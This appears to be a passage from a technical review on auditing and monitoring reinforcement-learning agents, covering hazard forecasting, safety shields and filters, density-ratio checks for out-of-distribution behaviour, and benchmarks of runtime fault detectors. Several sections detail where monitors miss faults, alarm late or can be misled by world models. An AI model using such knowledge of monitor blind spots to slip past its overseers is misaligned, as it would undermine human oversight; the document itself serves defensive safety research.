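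Here are the chances of ever entering the stairs for a robot whose present policy is to go left at A:

| Where the robot is | Present policy | Maximum over policies | Minimum over policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| In the corridor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On the stairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An audit of the present policy finds no risk at A, but the maximum over policies shows that a different policy could create one. Once the agent is in the corridor, changing the policy no longer affects the risk.

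Scarbro and colleagues use the minimum chance of entry across policies to build a *shield*, which blocks an action unless some policy could then keep the chance of entry within n steps at or below a limit λ. In their study of aircraft taxiing with an imperfect camera system, the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable at every position in a set that probably contains the true one.

The small risks that a shield permits for each action add up over a run. For an agent that perceives its state perfectly, the chance of entering an unsafe state within n′ steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′, where λ is the risk permitted per action. This holds if the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck in one where the shield blocks every action. With λ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 39%. To guarantee 1% over 50 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0002. An auditor who sets an alarm threshold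 for single actions also has to account for the length of the run.

### Computing the range of possible futures

In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) choose features of the state and action, such as being in the bay or on the stairs, and compute each feature's expected discounted total for all policies at once. The *successor feature set* contains all these results.

For the robot at A, scaled so that the weights add up to one, *left* gives the bay 1 and the stairs 0, while *right* gives them 0.72 and 0.18. A fair coin toss gives 0.86 and 0.09, and other mixtures fill in the line between the two end points. Since a policy may always randomise, the set never has gaps or dents. It satisfies

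Φ(s) = conv ⋃ₐ [ f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) ]

Here f(s, a) is the list of features for the current state and action, and Φ(s) is the set of achievable totals from state s. The sum over next states s′ takes every combination of one point from each of their sets. The union ⋃ₐ collects the results for every first action a, and conv adds all mixtures of those results.

If the auditor makes the hazards permanent, so the agent can't leave them, and uses "in the hazard set" as a feature, the highest and lowest values in the scaled set are the largest and smallest discounted chances of entry that any policy can produce. The method can also construct a policy that achieves a given point, or show that no policy does. An auditor could use it to look for a policy that still makes most deliveries but often ends on the stairs, and then check whether training might push the agent toward that policy.

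The calculation needs an accurate model of the environment, and an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore kept only the most extreme points in a limited number of directions. They tested this on two small problems, an 18 × 18 gridworld and a car on a hill whose position and speed they divided into a 12 × 12 grid. In other directions, some error remained however long the calculation ran, although storing more points reduced it. Leaving out extreme points makes the set too small, so an auditor may underestimate the worst case unless the hazard is one of the chosen directions.

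### Combining occupancy models

Learned occupancy models can be used to explore larger environments, though they don't cover every policy. In 2026, Farebrother and colleagues trained a network that takes a state, an action, a discount factor and a code for the policy as inputs. In their experiments the code was a goal, so a single network could forecast what the agent would do on its way to many different places.

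The network can also evaluate policies in sequence. Suppose the agent starts with one policy and, at each step, switches permanently to a second with probability α. The agent continues with the first policy only if it neither stops nor switches, so the discount factor for this phase is β = γ(1 − α). The auditor draws a state from the first policy's model with discount factor β, then uses that state as the starting point for a draw from the second policy's model with discount factor γ. The first sample gets a weight of (1 − γ)/(1 − β) and the second gets (γ − β)/(1 − β). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. Farebrother and colleagues prove that this gives the correct occupancy for the combined policy if the individual models are exact.

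Their planning results show why an auditor should test sequences of goals as well as single goals. In a task with four cubes, a robot arm trained by imitation never succeeded when given only the final goal. When a planner gave the same arm a sequence of intermediate goals, it succeeded 76% of the time. If that arrangement of cubes had been dangerous, an auditor who tried only the final goal would have concluded that the arm couldn't produce it.

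The auditor could look for hazards by rewarding the planner for reaching states in the hazard set. The planner sampled up to 1,024 candidate sequences of goals, estimated the value of each and chose the best. A search like this can miss a dangerous sequence, so finding none doesn't prove that the hazard is out of reach. It can also raise false alarms, because choosing the highest of many estimates favours sequences whose risk the model overstates, for example because its samples pass through a wall. The auditor would need to replay the candidates rated most dangerous in a simulator before concluding anything.

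### The point of no return

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) study how to warn that an agent can no longer avoid danger. A world model compresses each of a robot's camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has already happened.

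The *safety value* of a state is the worst margin that the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe from there on:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

E averages over the next latent states z′ that the world model predicts for action a. If V is negative, the method treats failure as unavoidable from that state, even if no failure has occurred yet. In practice, the researchers added a discount factor and approximated V using reinforcement learning inside the world model.

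In the main simulated experiment, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either red block over. It could touch, push and tilt them. In one recorded sequence, the arm hit the red blocks too hard. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they had begun to tip and the arm could no longer stop them from falling. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were lying down.

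The researchers then used the safety value to control a *filter*, which replaced the arm's action with a safer one when the predicted value fell too low. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered arm toppled a block in 36% and lifted the green block safely in the other 64%. With the filter, it toppled a block in 20% and succeeded in 80%. Chance may explain some of this difference, which amounts to eight runs. An alternative filter that limited the estimated risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. The arm toppled blocks in 28% of runs at a threshold of 0.1 and 22% at 0.05, but at 0.05 it also never finished the task in 70% of runs.

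For a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, the researchers could compare the safety value with an exact solution. Working from images, the method wrongly classed about 1.4% of the doomed states as safe. This is good evidence for the approach, but the world model had trained on 2,000 runs of random driving, which covered the small test area thoroughly.

With another world model, trained on runs without right turns, the method classed states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car. Actions missing from the training data thus make dangers look harder to avoid. But a forecast of which hazards an agent *can* enter would omit any that the car could reach only by turning right.

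The average in the formula can also hide risk. If the stairs have a margin of −1 and everything else has +1, the corridor's safety value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which counts as safe despite the 20% chance of a fall. Nakamura and colleagues say one could replace the average with a tail measure such as CVaR or with the worst of several samples. With the worst-sample option, the corridor would get −1 if any of the samples was the stairs.

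### Who labels the hazards

Each of these forecasts depends on someone deciding what counts as dangerous. In the block experiment, the simulator supplied the labels from the blocks' angles. Mani and colleagues relied on a cost signal or on a run ending early, so their method would learn nothing about a harm that neither affects that signal nor stops the run. When Nakamura and colleagues taught a real robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, they labelled the images by hand.

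*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the hazard while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, the filter uses random images from the world model's data as hazards and learns a safety value that depends on both the current state and the hazard image. The hazard set therefore doesn't have to be fixed before training. An occupancy model with permanent hazards could in principle take the hazard as an input in the same way.

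The filter also needs a threshold for how similar a state must be to the image before it counts as the same hazard. The researchers set this threshold with labelled pairs of images, so that the method recognises a chosen share of true matches, such as 90%. In the simulated car task, which they tested with 50 different hazard images, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states was 94%, compared with 97% for a filter trained for one fixed hazard. The filter wrongly classed 8% of the unsafe states as safe. This rose to 48% when the researchers compared the world model's latent states directly, without first training a network to learn which similarities matter.

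On a real table, a person steered a robot arm that swept sweets with a brush, and the filter kept the sweets away from whichever area the user's image showed. It also recognised an area between two of the regions that the researchers had trained fixed filters to avoid, while none of those fixed filters reacted. The method is limited because the user's image has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and the network that judges similarity needs many labels.

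### Dangers without a label or an example

If a danger is in the data but has no label, the model can predict it without anyone noticing. If the overseer never marked the stairs as dangerous, an occupancy model trained on enough right turns would still give them a mass of 0.18, and the overseer could correct the forecast as soon as someone added the label. To find such cases, an auditor could sort the model's samples into safe states, hazards and unassessed states, then have people review the most common unassessed ones. For going right from A, the audit would then list 0.18 as unassessed, which is more informative than reporting a hazard mass of zero.

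If a danger is labelled but the record contains no entry into it, like the stairs after the ten lucky trips, the forecast is likely to be too low. The auditor can at least count the recorded entries into each labelled hazard. If there are none, the number of attempts is a better guide to the risk than the model's forecast. Ten independent safe trips are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of falling as high as 26% on each trip.

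A forecast can also fail when the hazard is labelled and has plenty of examples, if the data don't cover how a new object behaves. Nakamura and colleagues trained their world model on 1,300 runs with bags of Skittles, including 150 in which the sweets spilled. The filter still prevented spills when they changed the colour of the bag or the table, but it failed with stiffer bags of M&M's, both plain and peanut. With the plain ones, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model predicted that they would move like the old ones.

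If a danger has neither a label nor an example, the auditor has nothing in the model to add up or review, and a low forecast is not evidence that the danger is absent. Methods that keep an agent's whole trajectory within its training data reduce exposure to such dangers.

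## Can it tell when behaviour goes beyond what the training data support?

The best evidence on this question comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates by acting. The agent usually estimates a *value* for each state and action, the discounted reward it can expect to collect from there, and favours the actions with the highest values. Its estimates for actions that never appear in the dataset are guesses.

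In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup used the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that agents assign to state–action pairs they have not seen. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse. Suppose one recorded action is worth 5, and ten unrecorded ones are all worth 0. If the estimates for those ten have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will be estimated at more than 5. An agent that was still exploring would try that action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't, so its policy drifts towards actions whose values are wrong.

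Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an offline agent learned from a million transitions supplied by an expert. It soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari video games, where standard algorithms trained on one policy's data did worse than that policy.

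Besides missing data, errors can arise when a pair appears in the record too few times to show everything that can happen after it, as with the delivery robot's ten lucky trips. Fujimoto and colleagues derive an equation in which such an error passes back to earlier states. For the robot, an error of 0.20 at the corridor becomes 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 at A, which is the entire occupancy mass of the stairs. Training also gives more weight to common pairs, so a model may fit rare ones poorly even when it has examples of them.

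### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

An agent can go beyond its record by taking a new action in a familiar state or by reaching an unfamiliar state, and the new action often comes first. If the environment has no randomness and hasn't changed, an agent that starts in a recorded state and takes only actions recorded in each state can reach only recorded states. It leaves the record when it tries something new or arrives where a recorded run ended. An auditor who checks only the states therefore detects this at least one step late.

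For this reason, most offline methods restrict actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model of the recorded actions and lets the agent choose only among actions similar to those the model proposes. They prove that in environments with finitely many states and no randomness, a simple version started from any recorded starting state does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reviews alternatives such as conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and BEAR, which limits how far the new policy may differ from the old one.

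Lim and colleagues stress that none of these constraints guarantees safety, because the record may contain unsafe behaviour. Their method starts from a policy that is assumed to stay within a safe set, and keeps the agent close to that policy. They note that even a policy fitted to purely safe data may give some probability to leaving the safe set.

### The density ratio

An auditor can measure how far a policy departs from the record with the *density ratio*:

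w(s, a) = d_policy(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

The ratio divides the policy's discounted occupancy of the state–action pair, counted from the starting state, by the pair's share of the record.

Suppose the delivery robot has only two states, the bay and the forklift yard. It starts in the bay, and in either place it can stay or move to the other. The record contains 1,000 actions, mostly from a robot that stayed in the bay and made short trips to the yard. A new policy goes straight to the yard and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the figures are:

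| State and action | Share of record | Occupancy under new policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay, stay | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Bay, go to yard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Yard, return to bay | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Yard, stay | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 |

The yard is fairly familiar. It makes up 11% of the record and 90% of the new policy's occupancy, a ratio of 8.2. But the recorded robot stayed there only one time in eleven, while the new policy always stays, a ratio of 11. Multiplying the two ratios gives 90. Splitting the ratio this way shows the auditor how much of the departure comes from being in unusual places and how much from doing unusual things there.

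The largest ratio over all pairs is the *concentrability coefficient*, here 90. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* defines it as the smallest constant C for which d_policy ≤ C × d_data at every pair, with the best policy as d_policy. A small coefficient means the record covers the policy well. It also limits how much the collision rate can rise under the new policy. If collisions follow 0.1% of recorded actions, and each pair is as risky as before, they can follow at most 9% of the new policy's actions. If 1,000 independent records contain no collisions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the old rate was below about 0.3%, but the new rate could still be as high as 27%.

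The auditor can use the old data to estimate how the new policy would perform, weighting each record by its ratio. In the example, ten records of staying in the yard carry 90% of the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 12 for the 1,000 records. If one of those ten records contains a near miss, the estimated rate of near misses rises from 0 to 9%.

### Estimating the ratio without a simulator

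The auditor can count the record, but the policy's occupancy is unknown unless someone runs the policy. *DualDICE* (2019) describes how to get the ratio from recorded transitions, starting states and the policy's choice of action in any given state. It looks for the function ν that minimises

J(ν) = ½ E_data[(ν − Bν)²] − (1 − γ) E_start[ν]

where Bν(s, a) is γ times the average of ν at the next state and the action the policy takes there. At the minimum, the difference ν − Bν is exactly the density ratio.

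To derive this result, we write x for ν − Bν. If we average x over the policy's occupancy, the later terms cancel and leave (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start, which is the second term of J. So J is the sum over all pairs of ½ d_data x² − d_policy x, and we can minimise each pair's contribution separately. For staying in the yard, the contribution is ½ × 0.01 x² − 0.9x, which is lowest at x = 90.

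The method doesn't need to know which policy collected the data. Training involves a second function, which is optimised against the first and should converge to the density ratio, but doesn't always. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reran DualDICE and reported some negative estimates, although a true ratio can't be negative. An auditor should check for negative values and check that the ratios average 1 over the record, as true ratios do.

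No estimator can make up for missing overlap. If the record contained no example of staying in the yard, the true ratio there would be infinite, and the recorded transitions would not show what happens next. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out a further weakness of simpler methods, which compare the two policies' action probabilities. When people made the recorded decisions, the analyst must first estimate how likely each decision was, and those estimates are worst for the rare decisions that get the largest weights.

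### Why checking one step at a time can lead to a dead end

A simple rule for staying within the data is to allow an action only if its density is above some threshold. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can fail. Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a hallway. The ramp makes up 30% of the data, but it leads to a loading dock where most recorded runs ended, so no action there makes up more than 1%. The hallway makes up 10% and leads to a loop where the robot can keep taking actions that each make up 10%.

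With a threshold of 5%, the rule allows both routes. If the robot takes the ramp, it gets stuck at the dock, where every action is below the threshold. Looking further ahead can help, but for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a record that leads even a planner with perfect knowledge of the environment to a state where every action has almost no data.

Their solution is to score each action by the lowest density the agent will have to accept later, assuming it does its best to avoid low densities:

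G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over time of −log P(s, a)

P is the density of the training record, so −log P is high for rare pairs. In the example, the ramp's own score is 1.2, but the dock's is 4.6, so G is 4.6 for the ramp. G is 2.3 for the hallway. A 5% threshold corresponds to 3.0, so the new rule allows only the hallway.

To compute G, one starts with −log P everywhere and repeatedly applies the update

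G(s, a) ← max { −log P(s, a), minₐ′ G(s′, a′) }

In the example, the first update raises the ramp's value from 1.2 to 4.6. A dead end ten steps away would take ten updates to show up. The update resembles the one for training an occupancy model, but it keeps the worst density on the best route instead of averaging over the future.

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a stable point. Similarly, if G is at most −log c for the current state and action, the agent can continue forever without using any state-action pair whose density is below c. An agent that takes only actions meeting this bound on G will always have another one available.

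The guarantee assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that the density model is right and that G is exact. Kang and colleagues also derive a version that allows for errors, but it divides the error term by c, so the guarantee is weakest when the overseer lets the agent use sparsely recorded pairs. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.9, a dead end that scores 4.6 counts as only 0.56 if it is 20 steps away.

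A model's predictions can also be wrong inside the data, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Like any density score, G depends on the choice of coordinates.

The experiments used a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a model of a diabetic patient's blood sugar. In each, planners used a learned model of the environment. The planner constrained by a Lyapunov density model performed best on all three tasks, ahead of planners constrained by ordinary density or by disagreement between several models. An unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. Performance depended heavily on the constraint's threshold. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, and with a strict one it stood still, staying within the data but not reaching its goal.

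Two details make the results less conclusive than they seem. First, the planners looked only one step ahead, which favours a method whose advantage is foresight. Second, the researchers used falls and other failures as a stand-in for leaving the data, and in the hopping and landing tasks they assigned very low densities by hand to the points where runs ended early. This gave the model some direct information about failure. They report no such labels for the blood-sugar task, where the method still did best.

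G shows whether the agent *can* stay within the data. An auditor could check whether it *will* by replacing the minimum over actions with the action the agent's policy would choose. The result would be the lowest density on the agent's actual route, at least if outcomes are not random. Nobody seems to have tested this version as an audit.

### Later methods and simpler ones

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to camera images. They had only safe demonstrations, so they made examples of unfamiliar states by using a learned model to predict where actions that were unlikely in the data would lead one step later. They then trained a network to give positive scores to demonstrated states and negative scores to the artificial ones. They also trained it to keep the score from falling too fast, so that a filter could correct the agent's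 actions before the score turned negative. In two simulated tasks, the filter reduced drift away from the demonstrations, but training encourages the network to meet these conditions without guaranteeing that it will.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* uses the agent's own estimated occupancy instead of the density of the record. The agent generates several imagined runs, and the method picks the one whose least likely state–action pair is the most probable. It then uses a segment of that run as a prompt and repeats the process with a second test. Over twelve simulated tasks, this cut one agent's average cost from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the permitted budget, with almost no change in reward. Costs fell in nine tasks and rose in three.

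*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* attributes its success partly to expert demonstrations that stay in safe areas, so that likely states are mostly safe. If the agent had learned from reckless drivers, the same method would steer it towards reckless driving.

A much simpler option is to stop the agent when it leaves the states an expert usually visits. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa did this during training in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems* (2019), after estimating, for each state, the probability that an expert's run visits it. They prove that the best policy under this rule earns at most H times the sum of these probabilities over the excluded states less than the expert, where H is the length of a run and each step earns at most 1. If those probabilities add up to 0.02 and a run has 100 steps, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

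In a small game about crossing a frozen lake, removing half the states barely affected final performance and made learning much faster. However, the rule checks only states, so it would not flag the robot that stays in the yard.

Tumay and colleagues applied a density safeguard to the problem of gradually reducing the support that a small pump gives patients with failing hearts, where trial and error is unacceptable. Their records from 379 patients included few examples of unstable patients at low pump settings. Their method lowers the reward for rare combinations of patient state and pump setting and raises it for common ones.

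The resulting policy scored 0.687 on a measure of the patients' condition, compared with 0.530 for the best alternative algorithm and 0.557 for the doctors' decisions. But these scores come from a learned simulation of the patients over six hours, and no real patient received the treatment. The simulation was trained on the same records, so it too had few examples of rare combinations.

### Why forecasts fail where the audit needs them

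An occupancy model trained on its own predictions has the same problem. Auditors most need a forecast after an agent's behaviour has changed, because the logs already cover the old behaviour. The model must then predict what follows from the new policy's actions. If the logs contain no such actions, training never corrects these predictions but still uses them as targets for earlier states.

Suppose the record contains no examples of staying in the yard, only of returning from it to the bay. The model may well ignore the action and predict a return every time. For the new policy, which goes to the yard and stays, the recursion then gives the yard a mass of 0.53, when the true figure is 1. This forecast satisfies the recursion exactly on every recorded transition, so the training error would be zero and the auditor would see no sign that the forecast was wrong.

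Even a few unsupported actions can make a long forecast unreliable. If the policy takes such an action on 1% of its steps, about half of the occupancy mass comes after the first one when γ = 0.99, and about 8% when γ = 0.9.

A forecast that goes beyond the training data may also look normal. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped back to a safe place. An auditor who only checked whether the predicted states resembled the recorded ones would have found nothing wrong. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* could have the same problem, because it also relies on a world model.

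Seo and colleagues measured how much it helps to check the action as well as the state. They trained on 1,000 safe drives, then used several detectors of unfamiliar predictions to decide which of the car's states were unsafe. The system classed 44% of unsafe states as safe when it used a density model of predicted states alone, and 13% when it used a density model of state–action pairs. An auditor should therefore compare the model's inputs with the training data before trusting its output.

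### Ways around the problem

The auditor can stop unsupported guesses from spreading backwards by returning to the simplest training method, which uses only future states from recorded runs. But the model would then predict that the robot entering the yard will return quickly, as it did on most recorded trips. Reweighting the runs to match the new policy brings back the problem of poor overlap. The method works best once the new policy has produced its own logs, but by then some of the behaviour the auditor wanted to foresee has already happened.

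**Comparing several models.** Models that start from different random parameters tend to agree where they have data and disagree elsewhere. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) penalises an agent using the largest squared difference between any two models' predictions. The measure comes from MOReL, a 2020 offline method by Kidambi and colleagues. It can also be used to flag a state–action pair as unknown when the difference exceeds a threshold.

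The detector should respond to ignorance rather than chance, so Seo and colleagues measure the randomness of the models' combined prediction and subtract the average randomness of the individual predictions. If every model gives the corridor an 80% chance of leading to the bay and a 20% chance of leading to the stairs, the result is zero, because the predictions are identical. If half the models give the bay a 100% chance and the other half give the stairs a 100% chance, the result is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. In the car test, this measure reduced the share of unsafe states wrongly classed as safe to 5%.

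They also built the measure into a safety filter for a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that didn't account for uncertainty and 20% with the filter that used the measure.

The models can agree and still be wrong. They all learn from the same record, so after the ten lucky trips they would probably all predict the bay. Seo and colleagues caution that their group of models is separate from the world model it checks, and may not reflect that model's real uncertainty.

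The auditor can have the system report "unknown" for whatever follows an unsupported action. For the robot that goes to the yard and stays, the forecast would be 0.10 for the yard and 0.90 unknown. This is less informative than a full forecast, but it is correct. ROVER, the method for training agents to cover more states, produces a figure of this kind with its imaginary sink state.

Seo and colleagues used held-out runs to set their threshold for support, so that a chosen share of new runs from the same source would stay almost entirely below it. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the system will detect unfamiliar behaviour. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe car states classed as safe rose from 5% to 57%.

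Treating everything unknown as dangerous can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In the block task, a filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but the arm ran out of time in 28% of attempts, compared with 8% for the better measure. An audit doesn't have to block the agent, so it can be more cautious than a filter. The auditor can respond to the unknown 0.90 by collecting more data, letting the robot stay in the yard under supervision and adding what happens to the record.

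## How quickly and reliably do deployed detectors raise the alarm?

A monitor for a running agent has less information than an auditor who reads finished logs. After each step, it must decide at once whether to alert someone, using only the states and actions so far. Most such monitors use one-step models and simple statistics, so their results are the baseline that an occupancy model would have to beat.

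### From score to alarm

A monitor computes a score at every step and raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Overseers rarely have examples of the faults they worry about, so they set the threshold from normal runs. One common rule sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores in those runs. About 5% of normal steps then trigger an alarm, or about 25 in a 500-step run. A stricter rule sets it at the highest score from any normal run, which nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more faults.

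*Conformal prediction* gives this kind of rule a statistical guarantee. The overseer sets the threshold at the highest score seen in n normal runs. If the next run is also normal and comes from the same source, each of the n+1 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the new run is at most 1/(n+1). *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 normal runs for each of its tasks, which gives a limit of 5%. With ten runs, the lowest limit this rule can guarantee is about 9%.

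The guarantee covers false alarms only, so a monitor can satisfy it and still miss every fault. It also requires the calibration runs to be representative of deployment, which *SAFECAST* (2026) says is often not the case in robotics. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors robot arms using a world model's predictions, lists the same requirement among its limitations.

### Changed states and changed transitions

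*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar situations an agent can meet, state-based and environment-based. In a state-based case, the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, as when the delivery robot is on the stairs for the first time. In an environment-based case, the states are familiar, but the same actions now lead to different results.

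A change in the environment can be impossible to detect from any single step. If someone props open another door from the corridor to the stairs, the robot's chance of a fall might rise from 20% to 50% per trip. A model that has learned both outcomes assigns some probability to each, so ending a trip at either the bay or the stairs doesn't look abnormal. Only the frequencies have changed, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many trips.

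The classical method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) review in *DEEDEE*. After each trip, the monitor takes the ratio of the outcome's probability under the new fall rate to its probability under the old one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Here a fall adds 0.92 and a safe trip subtracts 0.47. For error rates of about 1%, the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches 4.6. The test is efficient, but it still takes about 20 trips on average, ten of which end in a fall on the stairs, so the alarm comes too late for an overseer who wanted to prevent those falls.

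### Eight detectors and nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on one trained agent whose policy stayed fixed. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test problem with eight state variables and four engine commands. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then produced 20 faulty runs for each of nine faults. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began a third of the way in, which left up to 334 steps to detect it.

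The researchers compared each score after the start of the fault with the score at the same step of a matching normal run, because scores can drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong. When they treated normal runs as if they contained a fault, the detector based on Lyapunov divergence still had an AUROC of 0.812. Its average AUROC over the real faults was 0.901 when they compared late steps with early ones, but only 0.539 with matched steps.

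The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at each detector's own threshold, or 334 if the detector never raises one.

| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | A next state unlike any that several models predict | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
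| Time-series features | Unusual averages and variation over recent steps | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | A state in a sparse region | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models that predict different next states | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | An input that a compression network reproduces badly | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state, adjusted for normal variation | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
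| Lyapunov divergence | Similar situations that develop differently | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations that add up over time | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The dynamics ensemble takes the action into account. Each of its models uses the state and action to sample possible next states, and the score is the smallest squared distance between any of these samples and the state that followed. It had the best average AUROC, well ahead of the plain density estimate, but which detector was best depended on the fault:

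| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive late | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 322.8 |
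| Engine command that sticks | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement too large | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement too large only when the main engine fires | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movement that gradually becomes too large | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The first five faults are edits to recorded runs, so the agent never reacts to them. Four of them are almost trivial to detect. The fifth, late readings, is hard to detect because each reading is a real state from a few steps earlier.

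The density estimate did better than the ensemble on the stuck engine. The log records the command the policy gave, not the one the engine carried out, and the fault soon takes the lander to unusual places. An auditor who saw this alarm would know that the lander was somewhere unusual, but not that an engine had stuck.

The fault tied to the main engine was the hardest to detect, with a best AUROC of only 0.636. Small faults are also hard to detect. The ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608 when the researchers reduced the severity of the too-large movements from 0.8 to 0.1 on their scale. These figures all come from one policy in one environment, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a general ranking.

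### Why the best detector alarms late

On average, the dynamics ensemble took 271.9 of the available 334 steps to raise an alarm, and it effectively never raised one for the fault tied to the main engine. This is because its threshold is set at the highest score from held-out normal runs.

A detector can rank steps well and still raise the alarm late. For example, the ensemble's error might usually be about 1 in mid-flight but reach 20 when a leg touches the ground. A fault that doubles the mid-flight error to 2 would score above the matching normal step nearly every time, so AUROC would be close to 1. But the threshold would be 20, so the alarm wouldn't sound until the error grew much larger.

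A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but also produce more false alarms, so a short delay alone is not good evidence that a detector works well. For late readings, the detector based on time-series features fired after 72.6 steps, far sooner than the ensemble, but its AUROC was 0.533, meaning it could hardly tell faulty steps from normal ones. Most of its alarms therefore probably had little to do with the fault.

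Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, measured the trade-off between raising alarms early and avoiding false ones. Their monitor estimates the probability that a run will end in a safety violation, with a confidence interval. They tested three alarm rules on 1,000 episodes of a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. When the monitor raised the alarm as soon as the upper end of the interval passed 50%, it did so at step 41 on average, with 11 false alarms. When it waited for the estimate itself to pass 50%, the average was step 49, with two false alarms. Waiting for the lower end to pass 50% moved the average to step 57 and produced no false alarms.

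### When faults are rare

With a mean false-positive rate of 0.378, most of the ensemble's alarms will usually be false, because normal steps usually far outnumber abnormal ones. For example, if one in 1,000 steps is abnormal, a detector with this false-positive rate that catches 95% of abnormal steps would flag 95 of them in 100,000 steps, along with 37,762 of the 99,900 normal steps, so only about 0.25% of its alarms would be true.

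This illustration covers single steps and uses an average over very different faults. For the fault that the ensemble detects best, the false-positive rate is 0.008, and about 11% of alarms would be true. The calculation is also generous in one respect, because the researchers chose the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps using the scores of those steps, which an overseer wouldn't have.

Faults usually last for many steps, so the monitor can combine evidence across steps. It might raise the alarm only if at least 17 of the last 20 steps exceed the threshold. If errors at different steps were independent, this rule would raise the alarm in 98% of windows that are abnormal throughout, but in only about two of every 100,000 normal windows. If one window in 1,000 were abnormal, about 98% of alarms would be true.

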